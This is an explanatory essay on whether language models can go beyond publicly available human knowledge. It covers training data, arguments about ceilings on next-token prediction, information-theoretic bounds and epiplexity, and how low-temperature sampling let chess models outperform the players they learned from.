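# Whether language models can go beyond publicly available human knowledge, and what superintelligence would mean

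## What the public record contains and what exceeding it would mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what should come next, one fragment at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. A model learns to make these predictions from an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, which raises the question of whether it can tell people something that none of them knew.

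The public record here means everything people have written or recorded and made publicly accessible, including web pages, books, photographs, films and published data. Whether a model can exceed it depends partly on how the model works and partly on what "exceed" means.

### How a language model learns

A language model is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run text through the network and adjust the weights whenever it predicts the next fragment badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns whatever regularities help it predict, without anyone programming in the rules of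 grammar or chemistry. Its predictions at this stage are always scored against text that somebody wrote, and some people argue from this that prediction caps a model at what those writers knew.

Later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and developers adjust it towards those that score well. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a checker, a procedure that tells good answers from bad without a person judging each one, such as the tests a piece of software must pass. Training with a checker can reward a correct answer even when no document shows how to reach it. Developers also train models to work through long intermediate steps before answering.

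Tools extend what a trained model can do. Web search lets it read text published after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. By running code, it can get the results of calculations nobody has done. With a proof checker, it can find out which of its own arguments hold. The most important checker here is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can verify every step. A claim about what "the model" can discover may be true only if the model has access to Lean.

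### What developers train on now

Leading systems are now trained on more than public text. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by the European Union's AI Act about the flagship model the company released in September 2026. Astra's training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Much of it comes from the open web, including Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But OpenAI also used private datasets from third parties, conversations with users of its products (subject to their privacy settings), and examples of real knowledge work created by experienced professionals. It also used synthetic data, which is generated by AI models, largely OpenAI's own earlier GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. NVIDIA's equivalent disclosure for its Nemotron models lists other developers' systems,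 DeepSeek and Qwen, as sources of synthetic text.

OpenAI gives no proportions, so an outsider can't tell how much of Astra's ability depends on public text. If a model states something that appears nowhere in public, a paid specialist may have supplied it.

Synthetic data is a less clear case. A model that writes training text makes no new observations of the world, but it may work out consequences of what it has already learned. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues review the evidence in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and find it mixed. Repeated training on model output can make later output more uniform and less realistic, but the method shows much more promise in fields where answers are easy to check.

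No model has been trained on the whole public record. In the revised version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with an uncertainty range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The largest training sets of the time held around 10 trillion. Much of the difference is junk. They think that, after removing duplicates, developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of web text without hurting performance. Still, a public fact can be missing from a model's training data, so a model may work out for itself something that is already public.

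### Five baselines

People who say that AI has or hasn't "gone beyond human knowledge" are often using different yardsticks. At least five are in circulation:

1. what one expert knows;
2. what the best experts in every field know, if one could consult them all at once;
3. everything the public record states;
4. everything the public record implies;
5. facts that only a new observation can supply.

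Models pass the single-expert baseline fairly often, at least on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that leading systems answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists do, although good test results tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 found published papers that solved problems Bloom still had marked as open, and Bloom said he hadn't known of them, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. On this narrow matter the model did better than the person who curates the list. It would not have done better than all the experts together, because they would have included the people who wrote those papers.

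To beat that gathering without going beyond the record, a model would need to find something that is in print but that everyone alive has forgotten. This isn't far-fetched. Models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* points out. (The same article defines superintelligence as exceeding the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, which is a comparison with people and leaves the record out of it.)

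Going beyond what the record states is trivial. Almost certainly nobody has ever written down the product of two randomly chosen twenty-digit numbers, but any computer can calculate it. People care about how hard the unstated result was to reach. A striking recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It had no known proof until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one that he had developed with Claude. A day later, two organisations that support the proof assistant Lean and its library certified that the proof was correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

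That proof went beyond what the public record stated but not beyond what it implied, and no valid proof from public premises could. Implied knowledge is what follows from the record by reasoning or computation, although nobody has stated it. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean, so the record already logically implied the Riemann hypothesis on November 19, and anyone with enough time and ability could have derived it. The example suggests that we can take little comfort in the claim that a model can only draw out what human knowledge implies, because nobody knows how much it implies.

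Some facts have to be observed because reasoning cannot establish them, either in practice or at all. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Physics may imply in principle how long each material will glow before it burns out, but Edison had no way to do that calculation, and much of modern engineering is in the same position. A fact can therefore be implied by existing knowledge without being calculable in practice, though more such facts become calculable as computers improve. Other facts, such as how many fish are in a particular lake this morning, cannot be calculated from anything in a library. Villalobos and colleagues think that models will probably need to learn from sensory observation or experiments to surpass human knowledge of the real world.

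### Knowledge that never enters the record

The baselines in the list don't nest neatly, because experts know a great deal that they have never published. Some of this knowledge is in private sources such as company databases, unpublished experiments and medical files. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms such as Facebook, and messaging apps such as WhatsApp, each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, roughly twice their central estimate for the whole indexed web.

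Some knowledge goes out of date before anyone could usefully write it down. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living from cargo vessels that would otherwise sail empty or half full, which depends on knowing which vessels have room this week. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, and he said such knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics because compiling statistics discards the local differences that matter.

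Skill is also partly missing from the public record, because people cannot put all of it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) made the idea famous. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may hold a wrong theory about it. Polanyi's examples also include intellectual work, such as medical diagnosis. A student can learn every symptom in the textbook and still be unable to diagnose until he has practised at the bedside. People recognise a face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police of Polanyi's day had witnesses assemble likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but the picture could serve only as one clue among several.

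Understanding AI argued in 2023 that this limits language models a great deal. A physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 200, and models should similarly level off near human performance on many tasks once they have absorbed what people know. Much of the knowledge that matters economically is also in people's heads and private files. The textbook comparison is persuasive about reading but less so about reasoning, since a student who stops reading and starts proving things can still discover something new, and the Riemann proof came from that kind of work.

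The part of the argument about private knowledge has also weakened, because developers now pay for some of what the web lacks. Hayek's kind of knowledge is harder to buy than the rest because it goes out of date. A record of last year's half-empty ships is of little use to someone shipping goods this week, so a model would need a live connection to the people or instruments tracking the ships.

It is harder to say whether the public record contains the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. Photographs of faces contain details that witnesses can't put into words, and a network can learn from them without anyone naming a feature. OpenAI reports more than a billion images in Astra's training data. But the company used its audio and video partly as transcripts, captions and other text, and a transcript of a swimming lesson leaves out most of how the swimmers move.

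Information can be missing from the public record and still be known to some people. For example, a model that reproduces a trade secret from a private dataset goes beyond the public record without adding to human knowledge.

### Retrieving, recombining and originating

The Erdős episode became notorious because of how OpenAI first presented it. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that Kevin Weil, its vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site means only that he hasn't seen a solution. The model had retrieved answers that other people had already published, which is useful but isn't discovery. Weil deleted the post.

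Recombining means bringing together existing pieces that nobody had put together for the purpose. Bloom hoped for much of this when he built the site. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes him wondering whether modern mathematics, with techniques Erdős never knew, could resolve many of the more obscure problems. In December 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported what looks like a case from another field. He said GPT-5 had solved an open problem with techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry than specialists would usually use. Peer review was still pending when The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* covered it.

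Originating would mean producing an idea that the record does not contain in any form, and this is where people begin to disagree. The Riemann proof shows why. Alpöge started from the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. That method relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, by Alpöge's account, he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

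This can be called recombination or origination with equal justification. The strategy was Stepanov's, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, interviewed by Eisenstadt and Metz (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*), stresses that the work builds on the efforts of many mathematicians. But the old method failed at a crucial step, and something had to replace it.

Whether a work is original or a recombination depends partly on how large a "piece" is. Every sentence is a recombination if the pieces are single words, while anything unpublished is original if they are whole arguments. No one has fixed a size in between. Edison denied that he had ever originated anything, saying of ideas that "everything comes from the outside". If Edison and Stepanov both fail a standard, it can't show that machines lack something people have. Critics have to use the same size of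 piece for people and machines.

There is also a factual difficulty, because showing that an idea is new requires knowing that it wasn't already in the literature, and nobody has read all of the literature. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted in September 2026 that it is often unclear how much of an announced AI solution already existed in print, and so in the model's training data. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that many AI solutions to Erdős problems proved less original than they first looked. The Riemann proof presents another obstacle, since its formal version runs to about 17 million lines and, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human yet fully understood it in December 2026. So although people know that the hypothesis is true, they can't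 yet say which ideas in the proof are new.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, said most experts agreed that AI could not solve problems that need "novel insight". A problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years presumably needed such insight. It is much harder to settle how much of it came from Claude and how much from Alpöge, since Alpöge chose the approach and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

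## Whether a predictor of human text is limited to what its authors knew

The case for a limit starts with how developers score a model during pretraining. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Its penalty is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the fragment the author wrote. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit if P was 50 per cent and about 6.6 bits if P was 1 per cent. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty.

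A model has the lowest possible average penalty when its probabilities equal Q, the true distribution of text, meaning how often each continuation follows each passage. Suppose that nine in ten writers who begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra", and one in ten with "Sydney". The best-scoring model gives "Sydney" a probability of 10 per cent. A model that put all its probability on "Canberra" would be right about Australia, but it would incur an infinite penalty the first time the text continues with "Sydney".

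### The argument for a ceiling

If perfect pretraining produces a model that writes as people write, the model seems to have no source for knowledge that people lack. The blog post *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) gives one of the best versions of this argument. The web contains no superintelligent behaviour, so fitting the web more closely won't produce any. More training might even make the model less capable. Children learning English say "goed" for a while because they overgeneralise a rule, and then they learn the exceptions. A half-trained model might likewise generalise beyond its human sources, then fall back to their level as its fit improved.

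The post separately argues that a model could know something and still not write it. Suppose a model had worked out how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their makers intend, and someone prompted it with "The solution to alignment is:". The real solution would still be a poor prediction, because people who write about alignment mostly write that nobody has solved it. Presenting the prompt as an excerpt from a 2050 textbook doesn't help much, because a passage on today's web that opens that way probably comes from a discussion of how to prompt language models. Training the model to answer questions changes whose text it predicts, but the people who wrote the example answers didn't know the solution either.

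Some social scientists reach a related view without mathematics. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, a job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's drafts. The model holds their writing as a "lossy JPEG", a compressed copy with detail missing. People, by contrast, perceive a changing world, build new theories of it and revise them. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write, and they think that making current models bigger won't enable them to innovate.

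This cultural-technology view allows language models to go beyond what any one writer knew. One of Farrell and colleagues' main comparisons is with the market price, which summarises facts about supply and demand that no single trader has. They write that such summaries go beyond what individuals know. They also expect that language models could reveal patterns in human writing that no particular person can see, and they see no reason in principle why some future machine couldn't seek out truths as people do. But they deny that present models are agents. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the point in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right, but a cultural technology can still help to produce something new, as Claude's share of the Riemann proof shows.

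### Why predicting can be harder than writing

The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that matching human text, which is the aim of pretraining, is harder than being human. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.) He imagines a web page that lists triples of numbers: the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Writing the page is easy, since the author picks two primes and multiplies them. A model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the next number. For large enough primes, nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

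Predicting this page is harder than imitating it, because a predictor has to name the triple that is actually there, while an imitator could make up any triple that looked right. The distribution Q puts all its probability on the true factor, so a model that matched Q perfectly could factor numbers that no person can. The ceiling argument fails because people can write text that no person could have predicted.

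Number puzzles are rare on the web, but plenty of ordinary text has the same property, because people write down what happens around them. The results section of a scientific paper records the outcome of an experiment, which scientists ran because they couldn't predict what would happen. News reports and tables of share prices are similar. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an essay about a hypothetical future GPT, gives the example of games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Someone who posts these games online may barely know the rules, but a model that predicted the moves well would have to play superb chess. The essay suggests thinking of the whole universe as the author of the web, with people as the part that types.

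Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a historical version in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe made nightly records of the position of Mars. Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but every couple of years it appears to go backwards for a while. Brahe never found the law behind this, but Johannes Kepler later used his data to show that planets move in ellipses. If a model were trained only on texts from before 1601 and scored on how well it predicted Brahe's next journal entry, training would favour whatever in the network helped it work out when Mars turns, even though Brahe himself couldn't have explained it.

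*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) describes doctors writing up patients with a disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record the fever, but a model has to predict the word "fever" before reading it. The model can predict some fevers by learning that coughs and fevers often occur together, but to do much better it needs something like a theory of the disease.

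Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess and act out his errors, though she is less error-prone than he is. But the comparison also suggests that a better predictor may not tell us more. An actress who plays the part faithfully will repeat his errors without revealing the right answers, just as the best predictor of sentences about Australia's capital will sometimes write "Sydney".

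### From the target to the trained model

All of this concerns a perfect predictor, which nobody has. Yudkowsky's argument shows that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but not that a real network with a limited budget will get there. The people who make the argument admit this. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't factor products of large primes. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* claims only that human authorship is no reason to rule out a language model learning superhuman chess from web pages, not that a model can actually do it.

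There are good reasons to expect a network to do parts of the prediction task badly. It lowers its average penalty fastest by improving on common text, and a page of numbers with their prime factors is a tiny part of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The network also does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it predicts, while a human author may have spent hours on the same passage. Yudkowsky takes this difference to show also how demanding the task is.

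Good prediction also does not guarantee that the network has found the underlying law. Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. This is a problem for the Brahe example, which describes nearly the same experiment. For more than a thousand years before Kepler, astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well using circles upon circles, although planets do not move that way. A network can settle on that kind of solution too. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the supplement that it is "a separate question" whether current designs, training methods and data are enough for a model to surpass its teachers.

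A network that learns something the people who wrote its training text didn't know may still not write it down. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* counts a model as knowing an answer if someone could extract it somehow, and suggests that models probably do hold some discoveries in this sense. But an unlikely continuation stays unlikely even if it is true. A prompt precise enough to make the discovery the most likely continuation might need so much information that whoever wrote it was already close to the discovery. One commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagined typing "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively" and getting a valid proof back. The real proof took a mathematician working with Claude, not just a prompt like this.

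This obstacle is serious for a model that has only been through pretraining, but much less serious for the systems people now use. Reinforcement learning with a checker rewards correct answers, even ones that few people would write. (Choosing only a model's most likely continuations can also filter out scattered errors made by the people who wrote its training text, as the next section explains.) *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* accepts that reinforcement learning can take a model past its sources wherever people can judge the results perfectly. It predicts that progress will stall elsewhere, because training gives no signal about abilities that nobody can assess.

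Both sides can infer too much from the word "predictor". One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post complained that its title is about what language models are, while its argument is only about the task they train on. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the same distinction against the sceptics in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that a person predicts her next sensations in the same sense that a language model predicts text. Calling a person a predictor leaves out nearly everything she can do, and the label may leave out as much about a model.

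### The data-processing inequality

Information theory offers what looks like a proof of the ceiling. It begins with a quantity called mutual information, written I(W;D), which measures how much a dataset D tells us about some fact W. It equals H(W) − H(W|D). Here H(W) is the average number of bits it takes to specify W, and H(W|D) is the number it still takes once we have seen D. If M is a model computed from D, then:

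I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D)

This is the data-processing inequality, and the proof is short. We can split the information that D and M together carry about W in two ways:

I(W;D,M) = I(W;D) + I(W;M|D)

I(W;D,M) = I(W;M) + I(W;D|M)

M is computed from D, so someone who already has D learns nothing more about W from M, and I(W;M|D) is zero. The last term, I(W;D|M), can't be negative, so I(W;M) is at most I(W;D).

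Random choices during training don't raise the limit, because they are independent of W. Neither does synthetic data that a model generates from what it has already learned. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that training on such data can improve models, even though the inequality seems to make the data worthless.

The theorem is correct, but it compares the model with the data, not with the people who wrote the data. Brahe's journal held much information about the orbit of Mars that Brahe never extracted. A model that extracted it would go beyond what Brahe knew and still satisfy the inequality. D must also include everything that shaped the system, such as any web pages, human ratings or laboratory results it receives later.

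A bigger problem is that the inequality ignores the work of computing. The number 8051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. In the theorem's sense, anyone who has the number already has all the information about its factors, so writing "83 × 97" adds none. But few readers will have known the factors before reading them here. A reader could find them by dividing by each prime in turn, which would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, or by noticing that 8051 is 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², and therefore (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The inequality holds whether or not she does this work, so it doesn't measure what she has found out.

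In mathematics generally, the standard measure of information completely fails to capture what people learn. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured the information in an outcome as log(1/P), where P is the outcome's probability. A theorem couldn't have been false, so its probability is 1 and its information is zero. By this measure, nobody learned anything when Alpöge released his proof. Shannon's theory works very well for sending messages, but it assumes that the receiver can do unlimited calculation.

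### Information for a reader with limited computing power

One remedy is to put a realistic reader into the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of the prediction methods that a particular reader is able to use. They then ask how well the best method in V can predict some target Y, scoring it with the same −log P penalty that developers use in pretraining. Call the lowest average penalty H_V(Y|X) if the reader sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) if she sees nothing. The usable information in X about Y is the improvement:

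I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

When V contains every possible method, this becomes Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose someone picks two different two-digit primes at random and tells a reader their product. There are 21 such primes and 210 possible pairs, so identifying the right pair takes log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits. The product supplies all 7.7 bits on Shannon's measure, but it supplies none to a reader who can do nothing with it. A note listing the factors would give that reader all 7.7. Most people fall somewhere in between. If the product is 8051, its last digit leaves only 50 of the 210 pairs, which gives about 2 bits to anyone who notices.

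Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create Shannon's kind. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with intercepted messages in code. A codebreaker with unlimited computing power could recover the enemy's plans from them, so the encrypted and decrypted messages are equally informative on Shannon's measure. But an army with limited computing power gets more usable information from the decrypted ones. Usable information can also depend on direction, whereas mutual information is the same both ways. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from their product is hard, so the primes provide more usable information about the product than it provides about them.

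This measure requires choosing the target Y in advance, which a language model's developers can't do because they don't know what people will ask. Finzi and colleagues therefore try to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in a dataset, regardless of its later use. They call this quantity epiplexity.

The definition imagines describing the data X with a program P, which captures the patterns in X and runs within a time limit, plus whatever it takes to fill in the details that the program can't predict. The best program is the one that minimises the total length:

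|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and the rest of the sum is what still looks random. A page of random digits has almost no epiplexity, because "every digit is equally likely" is a very short program and nothing longer would help. An endless 010101 also has little structure, and almost no randomness. Epiplexity is high when a long program reduces the rest of the sum by more than its own added length. For a neural network, a rough estimate is the total, over the course of training, of how far the penalty was above its final level. If the penalty keeps falling for a long time, the network is probably absorbing a lot of structure.

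Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of black and white cells that change step by step, with each cell's next colour depending only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. They took random starting rows of 64 cells, ran a simple rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the outcome. The models learned rule 15's repeating pattern almost at once. They made no progress with rule 30, because the outcome looked random to them. With rule 54, the penalty kept falling slowly and the estimated epiplexity was high. Rule 54 had produced far more for the models to learn than the other two rules, although all three were equally short and ran for the same number of steps.

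Another experiment bears directly on the ceiling argument, which the researchers reject. A generating program takes 32 random cells, applies rule 30 four times, and then hides some of the starting cells. To predict the outcome well from the cells it can see, the model must work out what the hidden cells might have been. The generating program never did this, because it had all the cells. Finzi and colleagues compare this with a remark about murder mysteries by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. An author can choose the murderer first and write the clues to fit, but a model has to work out the murderer from the clues to predict the name the detective reveals.

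The computing needed to solve the problem grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model were trying every combination. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's argument, since the training target required an ability that the source of the data lacked, but it also supports the objection, since learning that ability soon took a very large amount of computing. The models did better on an easier version, in which the researchers generated sequences from a table of the chances that any of eight symbols would follow any other, and hid part of the table. The models learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence itself, a method that appeared nowhere in the generating program.

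These experiments used small models and artificial data, so they show what is possible more than what happens when a company trains on the web. Epiplexity also measures the amount of structure, not its value. In a test with chess records, models that saw the final board before the moves absorbed more structure than models that saw the same games in the usual order. They were clearly better at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at solving chess puzzles. For any fixed dataset, the estimates level off as computing power grows, so there is still a limit, although it isn't set by what the authors understood.

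### Which facts the bound covers

The data-processing inequality limits what a model can learn about a fact that its data don't determine. For example, a model can use data on similar lakes to give a sensible range for the number of fish in a lake this morning, but somebody has to count the fish to narrow that range further.

Text settles many questions only in part, and these are easy to misjudge. Brahe believed that the sun goes round the earth and the other planets go round the sun. With the right orbits filled in, his scheme puts every planet in the same place in the sky as a sun-centred scheme does. A model could therefore have learned to predict his Mars entries perfectly without being able to tell from them which body moves. Direct evidence that the earth moves came in the eighteenth century, from finer measurements of the stars. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* argues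 more generally that a great many hypotheses can fit the same text, and that even a perfect reasoner would then have to spread its confidence among them. Scientists run experiments because controlling the other variables lets them rule hypotheses out. The doctors' notes on the mysterious disease might show that patients who took a certain drug recovered more often, without showing whether the drug was the reason.

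For implied knowledge, the inequality does not limit a model to what people have stated or understood. Mathlib implied the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof, just as the number 8051 determines its factors before anyone computes them. The limit is the amount of computation required, which depends heavily on the method. Trial division finds the factors of 8051 in 23 steps, while recognizing it as a difference of two squares finds them in one. For most open problems, nobody knows whether a comparable shortcut exists.

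## How a model can outperform the people whose text it learned from

In the example of Australia's capital, a perfect predictor answers "Sydney" one time in ten, because one writer in ten does. Having the model always produce the most likely continuation, "Canberra", removes this error without further training. The model is then more reliable than the ten writers are on average, but no more reliable than the nine who knew the answer. It can do better than every one of its sources only if they all make mistakes and those mistakes differ.

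Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence*. Transcendence means that a model outperforms every source of its training data at the task those sources were doing. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already listed noise cancelling out as one of five ways a model might surpass the people it imitates. Long before that, Francis Galton made a similar point about a crowd at a fair guessing the weight of an ox. Zhang and colleagues worked out when the effect should occur in a model and tested it on chess.

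### Temperature

The setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely continuations is its temperature, written τ. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature τ it chooses that option with probability:

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it assigned to that option. Lower temperatures raise every probability to a higher power, which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely option.

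Suppose that in some chess position players choose the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of six other moves 10 per cent of the time. A model that chooses moves at the same rates also picks the best one 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, we square the probabilities, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each of the others. The model then picks the best move 0.16/0.22, or 73 per cent, of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, it picks the best move 98 per cent of the time.

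The players in this example don't have to be good. Even if each one chose the right move only 40 per cent of the time, the model would still almost always choose it, because the players' mistakes would be spread over six other moves and the right move would still be the most common choice.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary in a simple setting. Suppose that k people produced the data, and that each was equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect predictor learns the average of their habits. If R is the average score that someone's answers earn, and f₁ to fₖ are the people, the model's score at a temperature of 1 is:

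R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

If a model gives each answer as often as the people it learned from do, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best person. At a temperature near zero, it almost always gives the most common answer to each question. If those answers together score higher than the best person's, the model outperforms all of them.

A model can outperform the people it learned from even when all of them are usually wrong. Suppose two chess players each find the right move in a position 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise one blunders with her queen and the other with his rook. If their choices are averaged, the right move gets 40 per cent and each blunder gets 30, so the right move is the most likely.

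### The chess experiment

The researchers used about a billion games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. They trained three small language models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. A rating of 1500 is about average. The models learned to predict the text of game records one character at a time, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

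To measure a model's strength, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. It lost a game if it failed five times to produce a legal move.

At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The 1500 model never surpassed the players it learned from and played at about their level.

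For the 1000 model, the researchers also used Stockfish to judge individual moves, in 100 games against Stockfish's weakest level:

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

A gain of about 2 percentage points per move adds up over the roughly 38 moves the model made in a game, and the gain was much larger in a few positions than in the rest. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare the model to a beginner who plays whatever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. Each player will sometimes miss a threat to the queen, but most of them won't miss the same one.

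To explain the 1500 model's failure, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The 1500-rated player lacks understanding, and a vote among players who lack the same understanding won't supply it. Consistent with this, the researchers found that players' choices varied less in the 1300 data than in the 1000 data, and less still in the 1500 data. They could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and three models are too few to establish the cause.

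A later comparison makes it less likely that the network was too small. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a stronger chess model and reports that this model beat the 1500 model by 363 rating points but beat Chess-GPT, a network the same size as the 1500 model that learned from other chess games, by 166. So a network of this size can play about 200 points better than the 1500 model did, although the two may also have differed in how they were trained.

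Zhang and colleagues also tested language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This shows that the models' output contained removable noise, but not that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text, since nobody compared the two.

### When people share a mistake

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose the most common answer more often, which helps only when that answer is right. If 55 per cent of people share one mistake and 45 per cent are right, a model that gives answers in the same proportions is right 45 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, its accuracy falls to 0.45²/(0.45² + 0.55²), or about 40 per cent. At 0.25 it is about 31 per cent, and near zero the model is almost always wrong.

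Adding more people doesn't solve this. Suppose that each of N voters is right with probability p, and that ρ measures how strongly their successes and failures go together, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for voters who always succeed or fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of voters who are right:

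p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If 100 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the share who are right has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. That share will usually be between 55 and 65 per cent, so the majority is rarely wrong. If the correlation between voters (ρ) is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 22 points, and the majority is often wrong. Increasing the number of voters to a million would hardly reduce the standard deviation.

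Language models are a good example of voters with shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in one test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always pick it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, finds voting among models competitive with more elaborate ways of picking answers, and its analysis identifies the independence of the models' errors as the decisive factor.

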